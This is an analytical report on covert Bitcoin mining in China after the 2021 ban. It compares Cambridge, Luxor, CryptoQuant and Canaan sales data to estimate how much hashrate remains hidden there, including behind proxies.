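# Covert Bitcoin Mining in China after the 2021 Ban

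## What did China ban, and how is mining measured?

Bitcoin mining is the computing work that adds new entries to Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain. Miners earn newly issued bitcoin for doing it. Until 2021, China had more mining than any other country. That year the Chinese government ordered it to stop, and within a few months much of the industry had shut down or moved abroad. Some of it stayed, and estimates since then have put between a tenth and a fifth of the world's mining power in China. Few other states have tried to end a large-scale computing activity within their borders, so the ban also interests people who ask whether governments could enforce a halt on training large AI systems.

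### Machines, pools and the price of power

A mining machine combines a batch of recent transactions, called a block, with an arbitrary number, runs them through a fixed formula called a hash function, and checks whether the result is below a threshold set by the Bitcoin software. Nobody can predict the result, so the machine must keep changing the number and trying again. The first miner to get a result below the threshold adds the block to the blockchain and collects the reward, currently 3.125 bitcoin plus transaction fees. A home computer could do this in 2009. According to Neumueller (2023), *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, miners moved to graphics cards in 2010 and then, from 2013, to ASICs, chips that can do only this calculation.

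Hashrate is the number of guesses per second. One terahash per second (TH/s) is a trillion guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a million TH/s. The leading machine from Bitmain, one of the three big manufacturers, ran at 11.5 TH/s in 2016 and 140 TH/s in 2022.

Machines also differ in how much electricity they need for the same work. The usual measure of efficiency is joules per terahash (J/TH), and lower is better. Since one joule per second is one watt, hashrate times efficiency gives power draw. Canaan, another big manufacturer, rates a 2024 machine at 18.5 J/TH. A mine with 1 EH/s of these machines draws 1,000,000 TH/s × 18.5 J/TH = 18.5 million watts, or 18.5 megawatts. With machines that need 30 J/TH, the same hashrate takes 30 megawatts.

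At the network's size in November 2026, a 140 TH/s machine working alone would win a block about once in 140 years. Miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines the hashrate of many customers and divides the rewards according to the work each has done. Every machine keeps a connection open to the pool's server and sends in its near misses, which are guesses that fail the network's threshold but pass an easier one. The pool counts these to estimate how much hashrate each customer supplies. The connection also reveals the internet address it comes from.

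Bitcoin sells for much the same price everywhere, and a mine needs little from its location except power, cooling and a modest internet connection. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap. Margins can be thin. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives daily earnings of about 0.000436 bitcoin per 1,000 TH/s, before pool fees. That was worth about $26 on 27 November 2026, when bitcoin was at $59,864. Machines running at 18.5 J/TH use 444 kilowatt-hours a day to produce 1,000 TH/s, so they broke even with power at 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The break-even price for 30 J/TH machines was 3.6 cents. Four weeks earlier, with bitcoin at $81,287, the 18.5 J/TH machines had broken even at nearly 8 cents. Miners switch off machines that lose money and switch them on again when the price recovers. Neumueller's model of the industry is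 based on that assumption and uses a default power price of 5 cents.

China's cheap power came from coal in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and from hydropower in Sichuan, which is especially cheap in the months when the rivers are full. Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) follows the manager of a warehouse in the Sichuan mountains, built under a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant. The warehouse held 80,000 machines and brought in an estimated 90 million yuan ($14 million) in the six peak months.

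### Why the total is public and the location is not

Nobody registers mining machines, yet anyone with a copy of the blockchain can estimate how many guesses per second all of them make together. The software sets the threshold through a number called the difficulty. Finding a block takes, on average, the difficulty times 2³² guesses (2³² is about 4.3 billion). Dividing by the average time between blocks gives the hashrate:

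hashrate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds per block

Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the difficulty to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes. In the period that ended on 27 November 2026, blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds on average because miners had added machines, so the difficulty rose by 7.61% to 145.09 trillion. With that difficulty and a block time of 600 seconds, the formula gives 1,038.6 EH/s, the figure that BTC Mining Markets reports.

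The method is sound but noisy over short periods because miners find blocks at random. They find about 144 on a normal day, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 12 in either direction, an error of about 8%. Over 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the error shrinks to about 2%, so a two-week average hashrate is more reliable than a figure for a single day.

A block does not record where it was mined. It holds transactions, a time, a link to the previous block and the winning guess. Many pools also sign the blocks they find, but a pool's customers may be in any country, so researchers have to get location data from the pools themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, did this from 2019 for its map of world mining. According to its *Methodology*, a few pools used internet addresses to sort their customers' hashrate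 by country and passed on the totals. These pools covered between 32% and 38% of world hashrate, and the centre assumed that the rest was distributed in the same way. Miners who connect through a proxy, a relay server that makes the connection appear to come from somewhere else, are counted in the wrong place.

Total mining across the whole network can be calculated from public data, but any figure for China depends on a sample and on miners not hiding where they are.

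### The ban of 2021

On 21 May 2021 the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, an economic and financial policy body under Vice-Premier Liu He, called for action to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The words come from the government's English report on gov.cn, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), where they are part of one sentence in a long list of financial business. Still, this was the first time the State Council, China's cabinet, had targeted mining, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*.

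Provincial governments closed the mines. Inner Mongolia had moved first, setting an April deadline to shut its existing mines, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan followed. On 18 June Sichuan ordered 26 suspected mining projects to close, and Hong Kong Free Press reported that power companies had until 20 June to cut off every mine in the province.

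China issued national rules in two notices in September. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the one on mining with the central bank and nine other authorities. It was dated 3 September and published on the 24th. The agencies justified it by citing energy use and carbon emissions, whereas the May committee had cited financial risk. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) summarises the terms. Nobody may invest in or build a new mining project, even under the name of a data centre. Existing projects must close within a time limit, and until then they pay higher electricity prices and get no loans or tax relief. Power generators, particularly small hydropower companies, may not supply miners through the grid or over a dedicated line. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency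 mining* (2021) adds that the central government would include the ban on new projects in its assessments of how well local governments were saving energy. The NDRC also put mining on its list of industries to be eliminated, as Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post.

The other notice, the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, is dated 15 September and deals mainly with trading. In it, ten authorities declared business in virtual currencies an illegal financial activity. The notice mentions mining only as something for the central bank and the internet regulator to monitor.

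The ban covered running mines and supplying them with power or money, but it did not make mining itself a crime. The mining notice is an administrative document that ranks below a statute, and its penalties are closure, higher electricity prices and loss of credit. That summer, before the notices came out, the manager of the Sichuan warehouse told Caixin that companies could no longer mine but individuals could, and that he planned to continue with a smaller number of old machines. The September rules, which were written in terms of projects and investment, did little to clarify the legal position of someone with a few machines at home.

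Chinese companies could still legally design, make and sell mining machines, and China remained home to the main manufacturers. Bitmain stopped selling to customers in mainland China after the notices, and the online marketplace Alibaba dropped mining machines, as NDTV reported, but no national rule then forbade such sales outright. The courts did make these sales riskier. When a buyer in Sichuan sued over three faulty machines bought in October 2021, the court declared the contract void because the machines were for mining, and ordered the buyer to return them and the seller to refund the 62,000 yuan. An explicit ban came only in February 2026, with a notice that bars manufacturers from selling machines within China, according to Tiger Brokers' *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations*.

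### What China had before, and what the network lost

China's share of world hashrate was shrinking before the ban. In the Cambridge data, it fell from 75.53% in September 2019, the highest on record according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021), to about two thirds through much of 2020 and 46% in April 2021. Part of the last drop may come from a change in the sample. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) points out that all the contributing pools were Chinese until early 2021, when Cambridge added Foundry, a pool with mostly American customers.

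The fall in world hashrate that summer provides a rough check on China's share. The Block reported a drop from a peak of 180 EH/s in mid-May to just under 90 EH/s at the end of June, and inferred that China had held between 50% and 60%. Rauchs measured a drop of 38% in June alone and thought it roughly matched China's share. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the lowest reading, 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, but few blocks arrived that day, so luck probably exaggerates the drop. The same article puts American hashrate in June at 26.18 EH/s, or 21.81% of the world total, which implies a world average of about 120 EH/s for the month.

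This evidence is consistent with a near-complete stop in China but doesn't prove one. If China had 46% of the May peak, or 83 EH/s, the fall of 90 EH/s was slightly larger than its entire share. If it had 60%, or 108 EH/s, about 18 EH/s could have kept running there without anyone being able to tell from the total.

By 21 December the network's hashrate had reached 193.64 EH/s, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance called an almost full recovery to the level before the ban. That figure, like the June low, is for a single day, so it is not directly comparable with The Block's smoother figures, which peaked at 180 EH/s. Much of the recovery took place in the United States, where hashrate rose from 42.74 EH/s in August to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022. Some of it also took place in China, according to the Cambridge figures, which show that the country's hashrate was zero in July and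 August and rose to more than a fifth of the world total in September.

### Three yardsticks

People who write about covert mining use three different quantities, and they often pass from one to another without notice.

The figure in most headlines is China's *share of world hashrate*, which also depends on how much mining happens in other countries. Canada's hashrate grew from 11.54 to 12.15 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022, but its share fell from 9.55% to 6.48% because hashrate in the rest of the world grew faster.

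The *surviving fraction* is China's current hashrate divided by its hashrate before the ban. It is closer to what most people mean when they ask how much mining the ban failed to stop. It can exceed 100% because miners replace old machines with faster ones.

*Electricity use* is hashrate times the energy used per hash. The NDRC set out to reduce it, and a power company could in principle notice it, but estimating it requires a further assumption about which machines the miners run.

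The three differ widely. Suppose China held a tenth of world hashrate in late November 2026, and that the average machine needed, in round numbers, 60 J/TH in spring 2021 and 18.5 J/TH in 2026.

| | Spring 2021 | November 2026, if China holds a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| World hashrate | 180 EH/s | 1,038.6 EH/s |
| China's share of world hashrate | 46% | 10% |
| China's hashrate | 83 EH/s | 104 EH/s |
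| Surviving fraction | – | 125% |
| Electricity use | 5.0 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |

China's share of world mining would have fallen by more than three quarters, but its miners would be making a quarter more guesses per second than before the ban, on less than half the electricity. The electricity figure is the least certain of these. If covert miners run older machines at 30 J/TH, as they might where power is very cheap, the same 104 EH/s takes 3.1 gigawatts.

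## Why did the Cambridge estimate fall to zero and then return to a fifth?

Mining in China probably never reached zero in the summer of 2021, and it is very unlikely to have grown from nothing to a fifth of the world total in a single month. Much of the swing in the Cambridge figures must have come from changes in where Chinese miners appeared to be, or in what the mining pools reported. The network's total hashrate is public and puts rough limits on how much mining the estimate of zero missed.

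### From internet addresses to country shares

The estimate depends on data from mining pools because only the pools can see where miners connect from. Outsiders can locate a pool's servers, but these may be far from the mining machines, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Four pools contributed data: Foundry, with mostly American customers, and BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC, which have Chinese roots.

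Each pool sent the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance its average hashrate from each country over a period of a day to a month, and could include a breakdown by province. The centre checked these figures against public data and combined them by hand, so that nobody could work out a single pool's figures from the published totals. It then calculated each country's hashrate in EH/s by multiplying the country's share of the combined sample by the network's hashrate. The centre never saw the internet addresses of the pools' customers, so it could not check whether an address belonged to a mine or to a proxy.

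The sample covered 34% of world hashrate from May to August 2021, 38% from then until November, and 33% in December and January, when ViaBTC supplied no data. The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads*, published in October 2021, puts the four pools' live hashrate higher, at about 62 EH/s, or 44% of the network.

Most of the centre's September 2021 estimate for China came from scaling up its sample. World hashrate that month was about 137 EH/s, so the sample contained about 52 EH/s. For the centre to arrive at 30.47 EH/s for China, the sampled pools must have reported about 11.6 EH/s from Chinese addresses. The other 19 EH/s came from assuming that pools outside the sample had the same mix of customers. In the extreme case that those pools had no Chinese customers, China's share would have been 8.5% instead of 22.29%.

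The sample was not random. Pools once based in China dominated it, which would tend to overstate China's share. The centre argued in its defence that these pools charged low fees and had attracted many foreign customers.

Before the ban, the method detected real movements of hashrate within China. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese hashrate rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. People in the industry had long described this yearly move from coal to hydropower, but nobody had measured it. Even then, proxies distorted the provincial figures. One pool's data showed so much hashrate in Zhejiang, a coastal province, that the centre attributed it to proxies and divided it proportionally among the other provinces. This correction left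 the national total unchanged because it only moved hashrate between Chinese provinces, but a miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy in Frankfurt is not counted in China's total.

### The zero and the return

In October 2021 the centre published its figures for the months up to August. Rauchs wrote that "declared mining operations" in mainland China had effectively dropped to zero. He took this and the 38% fall in world hashrate in June as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at once. The next release, in May 2022, covered September to January. It put China's share at 22.29% in September and 21.11%, or about 39.6 EH/s, in January.

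The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought that many miners had probably kept operating behind foreign proxies after the ban, then switched to proxies inside China as they grew more confident. A local proxy still hides the site, but the pool then counts the miner in China. The centre did not believe that the machines had come back so quickly. At 60 joules per terahash, 30.47 EH/s takes about 1.8 gigawatts, and miners would have needed longer than a month to find or build hidden sites with that much power. In The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*, Alexander Neumueller, who led the project, said it was not clear how many miners had really unplugged in July and August.

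The centre's best evidence that miners used foreign proxies came from Germany and Ireland. In August 2021 its data showed 4.48% of world hashrate in Germany and 4.68% in Ireland, or about 11 EH/s together. At 60 J/TH, machines with that hashrate would use roughly 660 megawatts, and the centre knew of no mines in either country that could account for it. The centre warns on its map that both figures are probably much too high.

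The centre also argued that network delay normally keeps this kind of error small, because miners with nothing to hide prefer nearby servers. A miner with a slow connection learns late about each new block and wastes work on the old one. If that miner finds a block, a rival's may reach the rest of the network first. But if a distant proxy adds 0.3 seconds to the round trip, the miner loses only about 0.3 seconds of work in every ten minutes, or 0.05% of income. That loss would hardly deter someone who might otherwise lose the machines, and the centre itself made an exception for sudden shocks such as the ban.

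Since the ban, proxies have probably hidden more Chinese mining than they have falsely added, because miners in China have a reason to disguise their location and miners elsewhere have little reason to appear Chinese. This should make the figure of about a fifth too low, but the make-up of the sample may make it too high. The published data are not enough to determine which error is larger.

The centre's account of miners slowly gaining confidence does not fit the monthly figures well. The September figure is an average for the whole month. If miners had switched gradually during September, the average would have been well below the level at the end of the month, and later months should have shown a higher share. January's share was slightly lower, so most of the change must have happened around the start of September. Thousands of miners acting separately would be unlikely to change proxies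 at the same moment, and the government issued its national rules against mining that same month.

A change at one or two pools would explain the timing more easily. They might have begun routing Chinese customers through local servers or changed what they reported. The jump falls exactly between the centre's two releases, the first ending with August and the second beginning with September. Ethan Vera, a co-founder of the mining company Luxor, accused the pools of lying to Cambridge by reporting no hashrate in China when there clearly was some. Bitcoin Magazine's *Why We Can’t Trust Hash Rate Data From China*, a guest post by Zack Voell, quotes the accusation and adds that nobody had any incentive to report mining in China. Vera's claim is unproven, but pools with Chinese roots had a motive to leave China out in the months after the ban.

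### Where was the missing hashrate in August?

The centre's figures put the United States at 42.74 EH/s in August, or 35.40% of the total, which implies a world hashrate of about 120.7 EH/s (42.74 ÷ 0.3540). China's September figures, 30.47 EH/s and 22.29%, imply about 136.7 EH/s (30.47 ÷ 0.2229). The network therefore grew by about 16 EH/s while China's reported hashrate rose by 30.5 EH/s, so the reported total for all other countries must have fallen by about 14.5 EH/s.

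If no foreign mines closed that month, those 14.5 EH/s were Chinese machines that the August data had placed elsewhere. The true figure could be higher, because some of the network's growth in September surely took place abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that hashrate in Kazakhstan kept rising that month. If all 16 EH/s of growth was foreign, then the whole 30.5 EH/s was already running in China in August. On these assumptions, China had between 12% and 25% of world hashrate in August, when the map showed zero.

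Real shutdowns abroad would lower the bottom of that range. This report has no country figures for September to test this, but the changes between August and January give some idea of where hashrate disappeared. The table shows the centre's figures in EH/s where it published them, and otherwise a country's share multiplied by the world total.

| | August 2021 (EH/s) | January 2022 (EH/s) | Change |
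|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
| China | 0 | 39.6 | +39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | +2.9 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | +0.6 |
| Ireland | 5.7 | 3.7 | −2.0 |
| Germany | 5.4 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| Iran | 3.8 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| All others | 16.2 | 21.6 | +5.4 |
| World | 120.7 | 187.6 | +66.8 |

Germany and Ireland explain little of China's return. If many Chinese miners had moved from German and Irish proxies to Chinese ones, both countries' hashrates should have collapsed, but Ireland's fell by only 2 EH/s and Germany's rose slightly. Ireland's share of the network shrank to 1.97% and Germany's to 3.06%, mostly because the rest of the network grew. Proxies in these two countries are good evidence that some miners hid their location, but most of the hashrate that reappeared in China must have been listed elsewhere.

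Russia is a better candidate. Its reported hashrate fell by more than a third, which the centre found hard to explain because Chinese miners had been expected to move there. It suggested that political risk had put them off. Yet The Block reported that BitRiver, a Russian company that hosts other people's machines, said it had signed deals with Chinese customers over the summer for more than 100 megawatts. That is enough for about 1.7 EH/s at 60 J/TH. Russia's August figure may have included Chinese miners who used Russian proxies and were later no longer counted there.

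Iran's figure fell by more than nine tenths, but totals by country don't show whether mines closed or miners changed proxies. Even if the falls in Russia and Iran were entirely real and had all happened by September, China would still have had about 6 EH/s in August, or 5% of the world total. Kazakhstan had real shutdowns, but the power cuts came towards the end of the year and the internet blackout in January, too late to affect September's figure.

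The pools may instead have left Chinese customers out of their reports altogether. Because country shares must add up to 100%, this would have inflated every other country's share. If China really had 22.29% in August, for example, the true American share would have been 27.5% rather than 35.40%. The Block's article on the May 2022 release gives an American share of 27.69% without naming the month. If that is the September figure, the American share fell by almost exactly the amount this omission would produce, and reported American hashrate dropped by about 5 EH/s in a month when the network was growing. American miners had no obvious reason to switch off a tenth of their machines. Kazakhstan fits less well, since an inflated August figure should have been followed by a fall. It would have needed rapid real growth in September to make up the difference.

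A change in the sample may also have contributed. Coverage rose from 34% to 38% between the two periods, and if the extra hashrate came from pools with many Chinese customers, China's estimated share would have risen without anyone moving or restarting a machine. This could shift the estimate by some percentage points, but it could not explain a reading of zero, because three of the four pools had once been the main suppliers of data on China.

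### Did Chinese mining ever stop?

Voell's article denies the zero and also argues that the hashrate online in China in 2022 "has always been in China", because so many machines could not logistically have left, found new sites and returned within a year. He is surely right that few machines left and came back. But miners can also switch machines off without moving them, and the fall in world hashrate in June 2021 is strong evidence that they switched off a great many.

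The size of that fall depends on the dates chosen and the amount of smoothing. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how decentralised blockchains are, reports a 65% drop in one month, from 197 to 68 EH/s. Those figures look like single-day extremes, which luck can exaggerate. The Block's smoother series fell by half, from 180 to just under 90 EH/s. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) states that the ban displaced roughly 75% of Bitcoin's hashrate. That is close to China's share in September 2019 but much too high for 2021, when the network's total hashrate fell by less than 75% even on the most extreme daily figures.

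If Voell's claim is literally true, the 30.5 EH/s that Cambridge found in September was also running at the end of June. Miners outside China would then have had only 59.5 EH/s of the world total of 90 EH/s. If they had about the same amount in mid-May, China would have had 180 − 59.5 = 120.5 EH/s before the ban, or 67% of the world total. That is higher than Cambridge's April figure of 46%, which came from a sample that probably leaned towards China, and The Block's estimate of 50% to 60%. China last had two thirds of world hashrate in 2020.

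Voell could reply that the price of bitcoin fell at about the same time, so some foreign miners may have switched off too. If they accounted for 10 EH/s of the fall, China would have needed a 61% share in May to account for the rest. That is not impossible, but it is still above the top of The Block's range. The required share would be higher if some Chinese machines had already restarted abroad by the end of June.

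The weaker claim, that Chinese mining never reached zero, has much better support. If China had at most 60% in May, up to 18 EH/s could have kept running there through the end of June. The August calculation gave between 14.5 and 30.5 EH/s, unless there were large shutdowns abroad. The two ranges overlap only between 14.5 and 18 EH/s, so Chinese miners probably brought some machines back in July and August. World hashrate rose by about 31 EH/s between the end of June and the August average. Rauchs took this recovery as a sign that miners had redeployed some Chinese equipment overseas, but part of it could have come from machines restarting in China behind a proxy.

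Restarting would also have been much quicker than the centre's argument about physical limits suggests. That argument applies to new hidden sites, but a miner who had stored machines for a few weeks could plug them in again wherever power was still available. Voell saw few signs that most owners of stored machines had managed this, but the calculation holds even if most had not. Most likely, the great majority of Chinese miners stopped in June, a minority carried on, and others rejoined them over the summer while the Cambridge figure was zero.

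### The map since January 2022

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says it updates its *Bitcoin Mining Map* monthly, with a delay of one to three months, but in March 2026 the latest data were still from January 2022. The map has no provincial data for China after the crackdown of June 2021. Anyone who cites its 21% share for China is therefore using a figure from seven months after the crackdown.

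The centre also kept using the old locations in its model of Bitcoin's carbon emissions. According to Blocktrainer's *Cambridge University again points to incorrect Bitcoin mining data in its model*, the centre warns on its website that miners' mix of electricity sources has probably changed a great deal since January 2022, and that the model may therefore overstate emissions by about 25%.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls the map data outdated in its 2025 industry report and describes the map as a historical record. It surveyed mining companies between June and September 2024 to get newer figures. The 49 companies that completed the survey had 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network, and 75.4% of their activity was in the United States.

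The survey cannot show whether mining in China had grown or shrunk. The centre offered the questionnaire in Chinese but collected no hashrate data from China, and none of the companies had its headquarters there. It recruited respondents through industry contacts and messaging apps and checked company details against public registers, a process that covert miners would have strong reason to avoid. The American figure of 75.4% also covers only the respondents' activity. Their American machines made up about 36% of the whole network (0.754 × 0.48), and the 52% that the survey did not cover could easily include a large Chinese share.

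The centre's report gives two conflicting accounts of mining in China. It cites a December 2021 CNBC story for the claim that some mining continues on a much smaller scale, and a 2024 Bitcoin Magazine article for the claim that the country may still have a meaningful share of the world total.

If the same four pools supplied data again, they would cover more of the network than before but would represent mining in China less accurately. In the second half of 2024, Foundry had 35.8% of world hashrate and ViaBTC had 13.5%, while Poolin and BTC.com had each shrunk to less than 1%. Together the four would make up about half the network, and Foundry alone would provide about 70% of the sample.

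## How much mining do later estimates place in China?

Luxor, a company that runs a mining pool and trades mining machines, has published estimates of each country's hashrate since early 2025. The first appeared in its annual report. *2024 Year in Review* (Farahani, Harper and colleagues, 2025) put China at 110 EH/s. Luxor co-founder Ethan Vera, who accused the pools of lying to Cambridge, helped write the report. Luxor launched an online map in February 2025 and updates it each quarter on its data site, Hashrate Index. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) ranks China third in the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States and Russia.

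| Luxor's update | World hashrate (EH/s) | China's hashrate (EH/s) | China's share of world hashrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 800 | 110 | 13.75% |
| Q3 2025 | 910 | 125 | 13.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,030 | 145 | 14.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 1,066 | 125 | 11.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 1,004 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Q3 2026 | 940 | 115 | 12.2% |

The world totals for 2025 are China's hashrate divided by its share. The table leaves out the second quarter of 2025 because the later updates give no clear figure for it.

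Each row is a snapshot from around the start of the quarter, not an average over it. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) had reported the peak of 145 EH/s by 9 October. The next figure, 125 EH/s, is from January 2026, after a crackdown in Xinjiang that Philpot blames for the drop. The row for the third quarter of 2026 gives the figure for June.

China's hashrate rose by almost a third in 2025, but its share of the world total hardly changed because the rest of the world added machines nearly as fast. In the first half of 2026, China's hashrate fell by 8%, but its share rose slightly because the world total fell by 12%.

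The network has grown again since June. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) put the 30-day average hashrate for late October about 13% above July's. Chinese miners' share of the 1,038.6 EH/s network in late November was about 11% if they still had 115 EH/s. If they had grown at the same rate as the rest of the network, they had about 127 EH/s.

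### How Luxor makes its estimate

Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes Luxor's method in one sentence. Luxor weights and combines mining pool data, records of where traded machines go, and trends in firmware use. Firmware is the software that controls a mining machine's chips, and Luxor sells its own version. Farahani and colleagues add that the map includes "best estimates", but they don't say how many figures depend on them.

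Some press reports wrongly describe Luxor's map as based on internet addresses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used that method, and Farahani and colleagues present their own as an improvement on it. They object that pools record the address from which a customer opens the account's web page, which may be far from the mine. Cambridge says its data are the addresses from which mining facilities connect to the pools' servers. If that is right, Luxor's objection does not apply, and proxies remain the more serious problem.

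Luxor's approach has an advantage where miners use proxies, because the broker who arranged a delivery still knows where the machine went. But Luxor mostly has data on its own customers. A miner hiding from the Chinese authorities has little reason to join a foreign company's pool or install its firmware, so the map probably relies more on trading records and judgement for China than for the United States.

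Nobody outside Luxor can check this estimate, because the company doesn't disclose the weights or give margins of error. It also doesn't divide China's total by region. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that several people in the mining-machine trade said new shipments were going to Xinjiang, but it could not verify this. Hashrate Index's list of top countries instead emphasises seasonal hydropower in Sichuan.

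Luxor is also not a neutral observer, because it sells miners pool services, firmware, machines, energy services and contracts for hedging their income, and the map advertises its data. But these interests give it no obvious reason to overstate or understate China's figure.

Some details suggest the figures are less precise than they look. China's figures are all multiples of five, so the fall from 120 to 115 EH/s is the smallest change the series can show. Luxor published two figures for Indonesia in January 2026, 20 and 22 EH/s. In the second-quarter update, Philpot reports a 1.35% quarterly decline for China, but the published figures show a 4% fall in hashrate and a small rise in share.

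Changes in coverage can also look like changes in mining. Pakistan's figure jumped from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in a single quarter, and Philpot acknowledged that this might reflect "previously unmeasured operations now being captured in the data". The Chinese figure could shift for the same reason if Luxor gained or lost a well-connected broker in China. The series is therefore better evidence that China has somewhere around 100 EH/s than of changes from one quarter to the next.

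### CryptoQuant's higher range

In late 2025 the blockchain data company CryptoQuant estimated that China had 15% to 20% of world mining capacity. Reuters reported the figure, and Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* summarises that report without explaining how CryptoQuant arrived at it. CryptoQuant can't have worked it out from the blockchain alone, so it must also have used something else, such as assumptions about where each mining pool's customers are.

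With world hashrate at about 1,030 EH/s, the range is 155 to 206 EH/s. The lower end is close to the 145 EH/s that Luxor reported at the time. If the upper end is right, Luxor attributed about 61 EH/s of Chinese mining to other countries. That is more than a third of the 160 EH/s it reported for Russia, or about a sixth of the American total. An error of that size in the American figure is unlikely, because listed companies that publish their hashrate own so much of the mining there. Russia's figure is harder to check, and some of the error could be spread across smaller countries.

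Reuters combined estimates from two sources when it reported that China's share fell to zero after the ban and then "crept back" to 14%. The zero was Cambridge's figure for the summer of 2021 and was almost certainly wrong. The 14% comes from Luxor's map, which did not exist until 2025 and so can't show a recovery from 2021. During 2025, the map shows Chinese mining growing at about the same rate as the network.

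### What sales of mining machines add

The same report cites sales by Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, as evidence of a comeback in Chinese mining. China provided 2.8% of Canaan's revenue in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. A person with direct knowledge of the company told Reuters that the share was above 50% in the second quarter of 2025. Canaan would not confirm that figure but acknowledged that sales in China were growing.

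Canaan's filings show a less steady rise than the Reuters comparison, which skips 2023. Canaan's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the American securities regulator, reports that 34.3% of machine and parts revenue came from outside China in 2023, 69.7% in 2024 and 58.9% in 2025, which leaves Chinese shares of 65.7%, 30.3% and 41.1%. Either Canaan sold a far larger share of its machines in China in 2023 than in the next two years, or the filing's figure for 2023 is wrong.

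A rising Chinese share doesn't necessarily mean that more machines went to China. Canaan said that uncertainty over American tariffs had disrupted its sales in the United States that year, which would raise China's percentage even if Chinese customers bought no more. A few months later, sales shifted toward North America, which provided more than 75% of product revenue in the fourth quarter, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Canaan, Inc. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. That left less than a quarter for China and everywhere else.

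Canaan (2026) reports that it sold machines with a total hashrate of 36.5 EH/s in 2025. If Chinese customers paid the same price per terahash as others, their 41.1% of revenue corresponds to about 15 EH/s. This is a tenth of the hashrate that Luxor placed in China at the peak, and less than half of the 35 EH/s that Luxor says the country added between early 2025 and October. Most of the machines must have come from other manufacturers or the second-hand market.

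It is also uncertain how much of Canaan's 15 EH/s went into operation in China, because the filing sorts sales by where the customer is, not where the machine runs. A Chinese company can buy machines for a mine it owns in Ethiopia, and Canaan does not stop its customers from reselling. Distributors elsewhere could also send machines to China, and Canaan says they account for a very significant part of its sales in some regions, such as Southeast Asia. So the sales figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum for new mining in China.

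It does show that Chinese customers were still buying new machines in large numbers four years after the ban. Some presumably ran them in China, since buyers would have little reason to route every purchase for a foreign mine through the country. But part of the growth may have come from customers Bitmain gave up when it stopped selling to the mainland in 2021.

Canaan's sales provide much less evidence for 2026. The explicit ban on domestic sales came in February, and the fall in the price of bitcoin reduced demand everywhere. Canaan's product revenue was $13.6 million in the second quarter, compared with about $165 million in the last quarter of 2025. With so few sales, one large order could completely change the regional percentages.

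### How far the estimates support one another

The accounts from Luxor, CryptoQuant and Canaan agree, but they are not fully independent. Luxor's estimate uses trading records, so a wave of purchases by Chinese customers would raise both its figure and Canaan's sales, whether or not the machines ran in China. TheMinerMag's account of shipments to Xinjiang comes from people in the same trade, and the newsletter takes its national total from Luxor. Luxor's *Changelog* (2025) records that Luxor and TheMinerMag have also worked together on other data.

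CryptoQuant may have its own data, but it has not published a method, so this can't be checked. Luxor's map was already public when CryptoQuant gave its range, and a CryptoQuant analyst would probably have known about it.

Cambridge's last figure provides a more independent check because it came from pool data. If the 39.6 EH/s that Cambridge placed in China in January 2022 needed 60 joules per terahash (J/TH), it used about 2.4 gigawatts. The same power would now support 79 EH/s with machines that need 30 J/TH, or 128 EH/s at 18.5 J/TH. Luxor's 115 EH/s falls between the two, so Chinese miners could have reached it by replacing the machines at their existing sites, without using more electricity. This calculation doesn't confirm Luxor's estimate, since nobody knows whether covert mining has kept the same power supply and the Cambridge figure has its own faults, but it makes a number of this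 size plausible.

A defensible range for mid-2026 is 75 to 160 EH/s, or roughly 8% to 17% of world hashrate. The lower end assumes that Luxor's figure is about 50% too high, and is close to the hashrate that fairly old machines could produce with the power used in January 2022. The upper end assumes that the true figure is about 1.4 times Luxor's, which was the ratio between the top of CryptoQuant's range and Luxor's estimate in 2025. Luxor's figure is a reasonable central value, mainly because nobody has published a better one.

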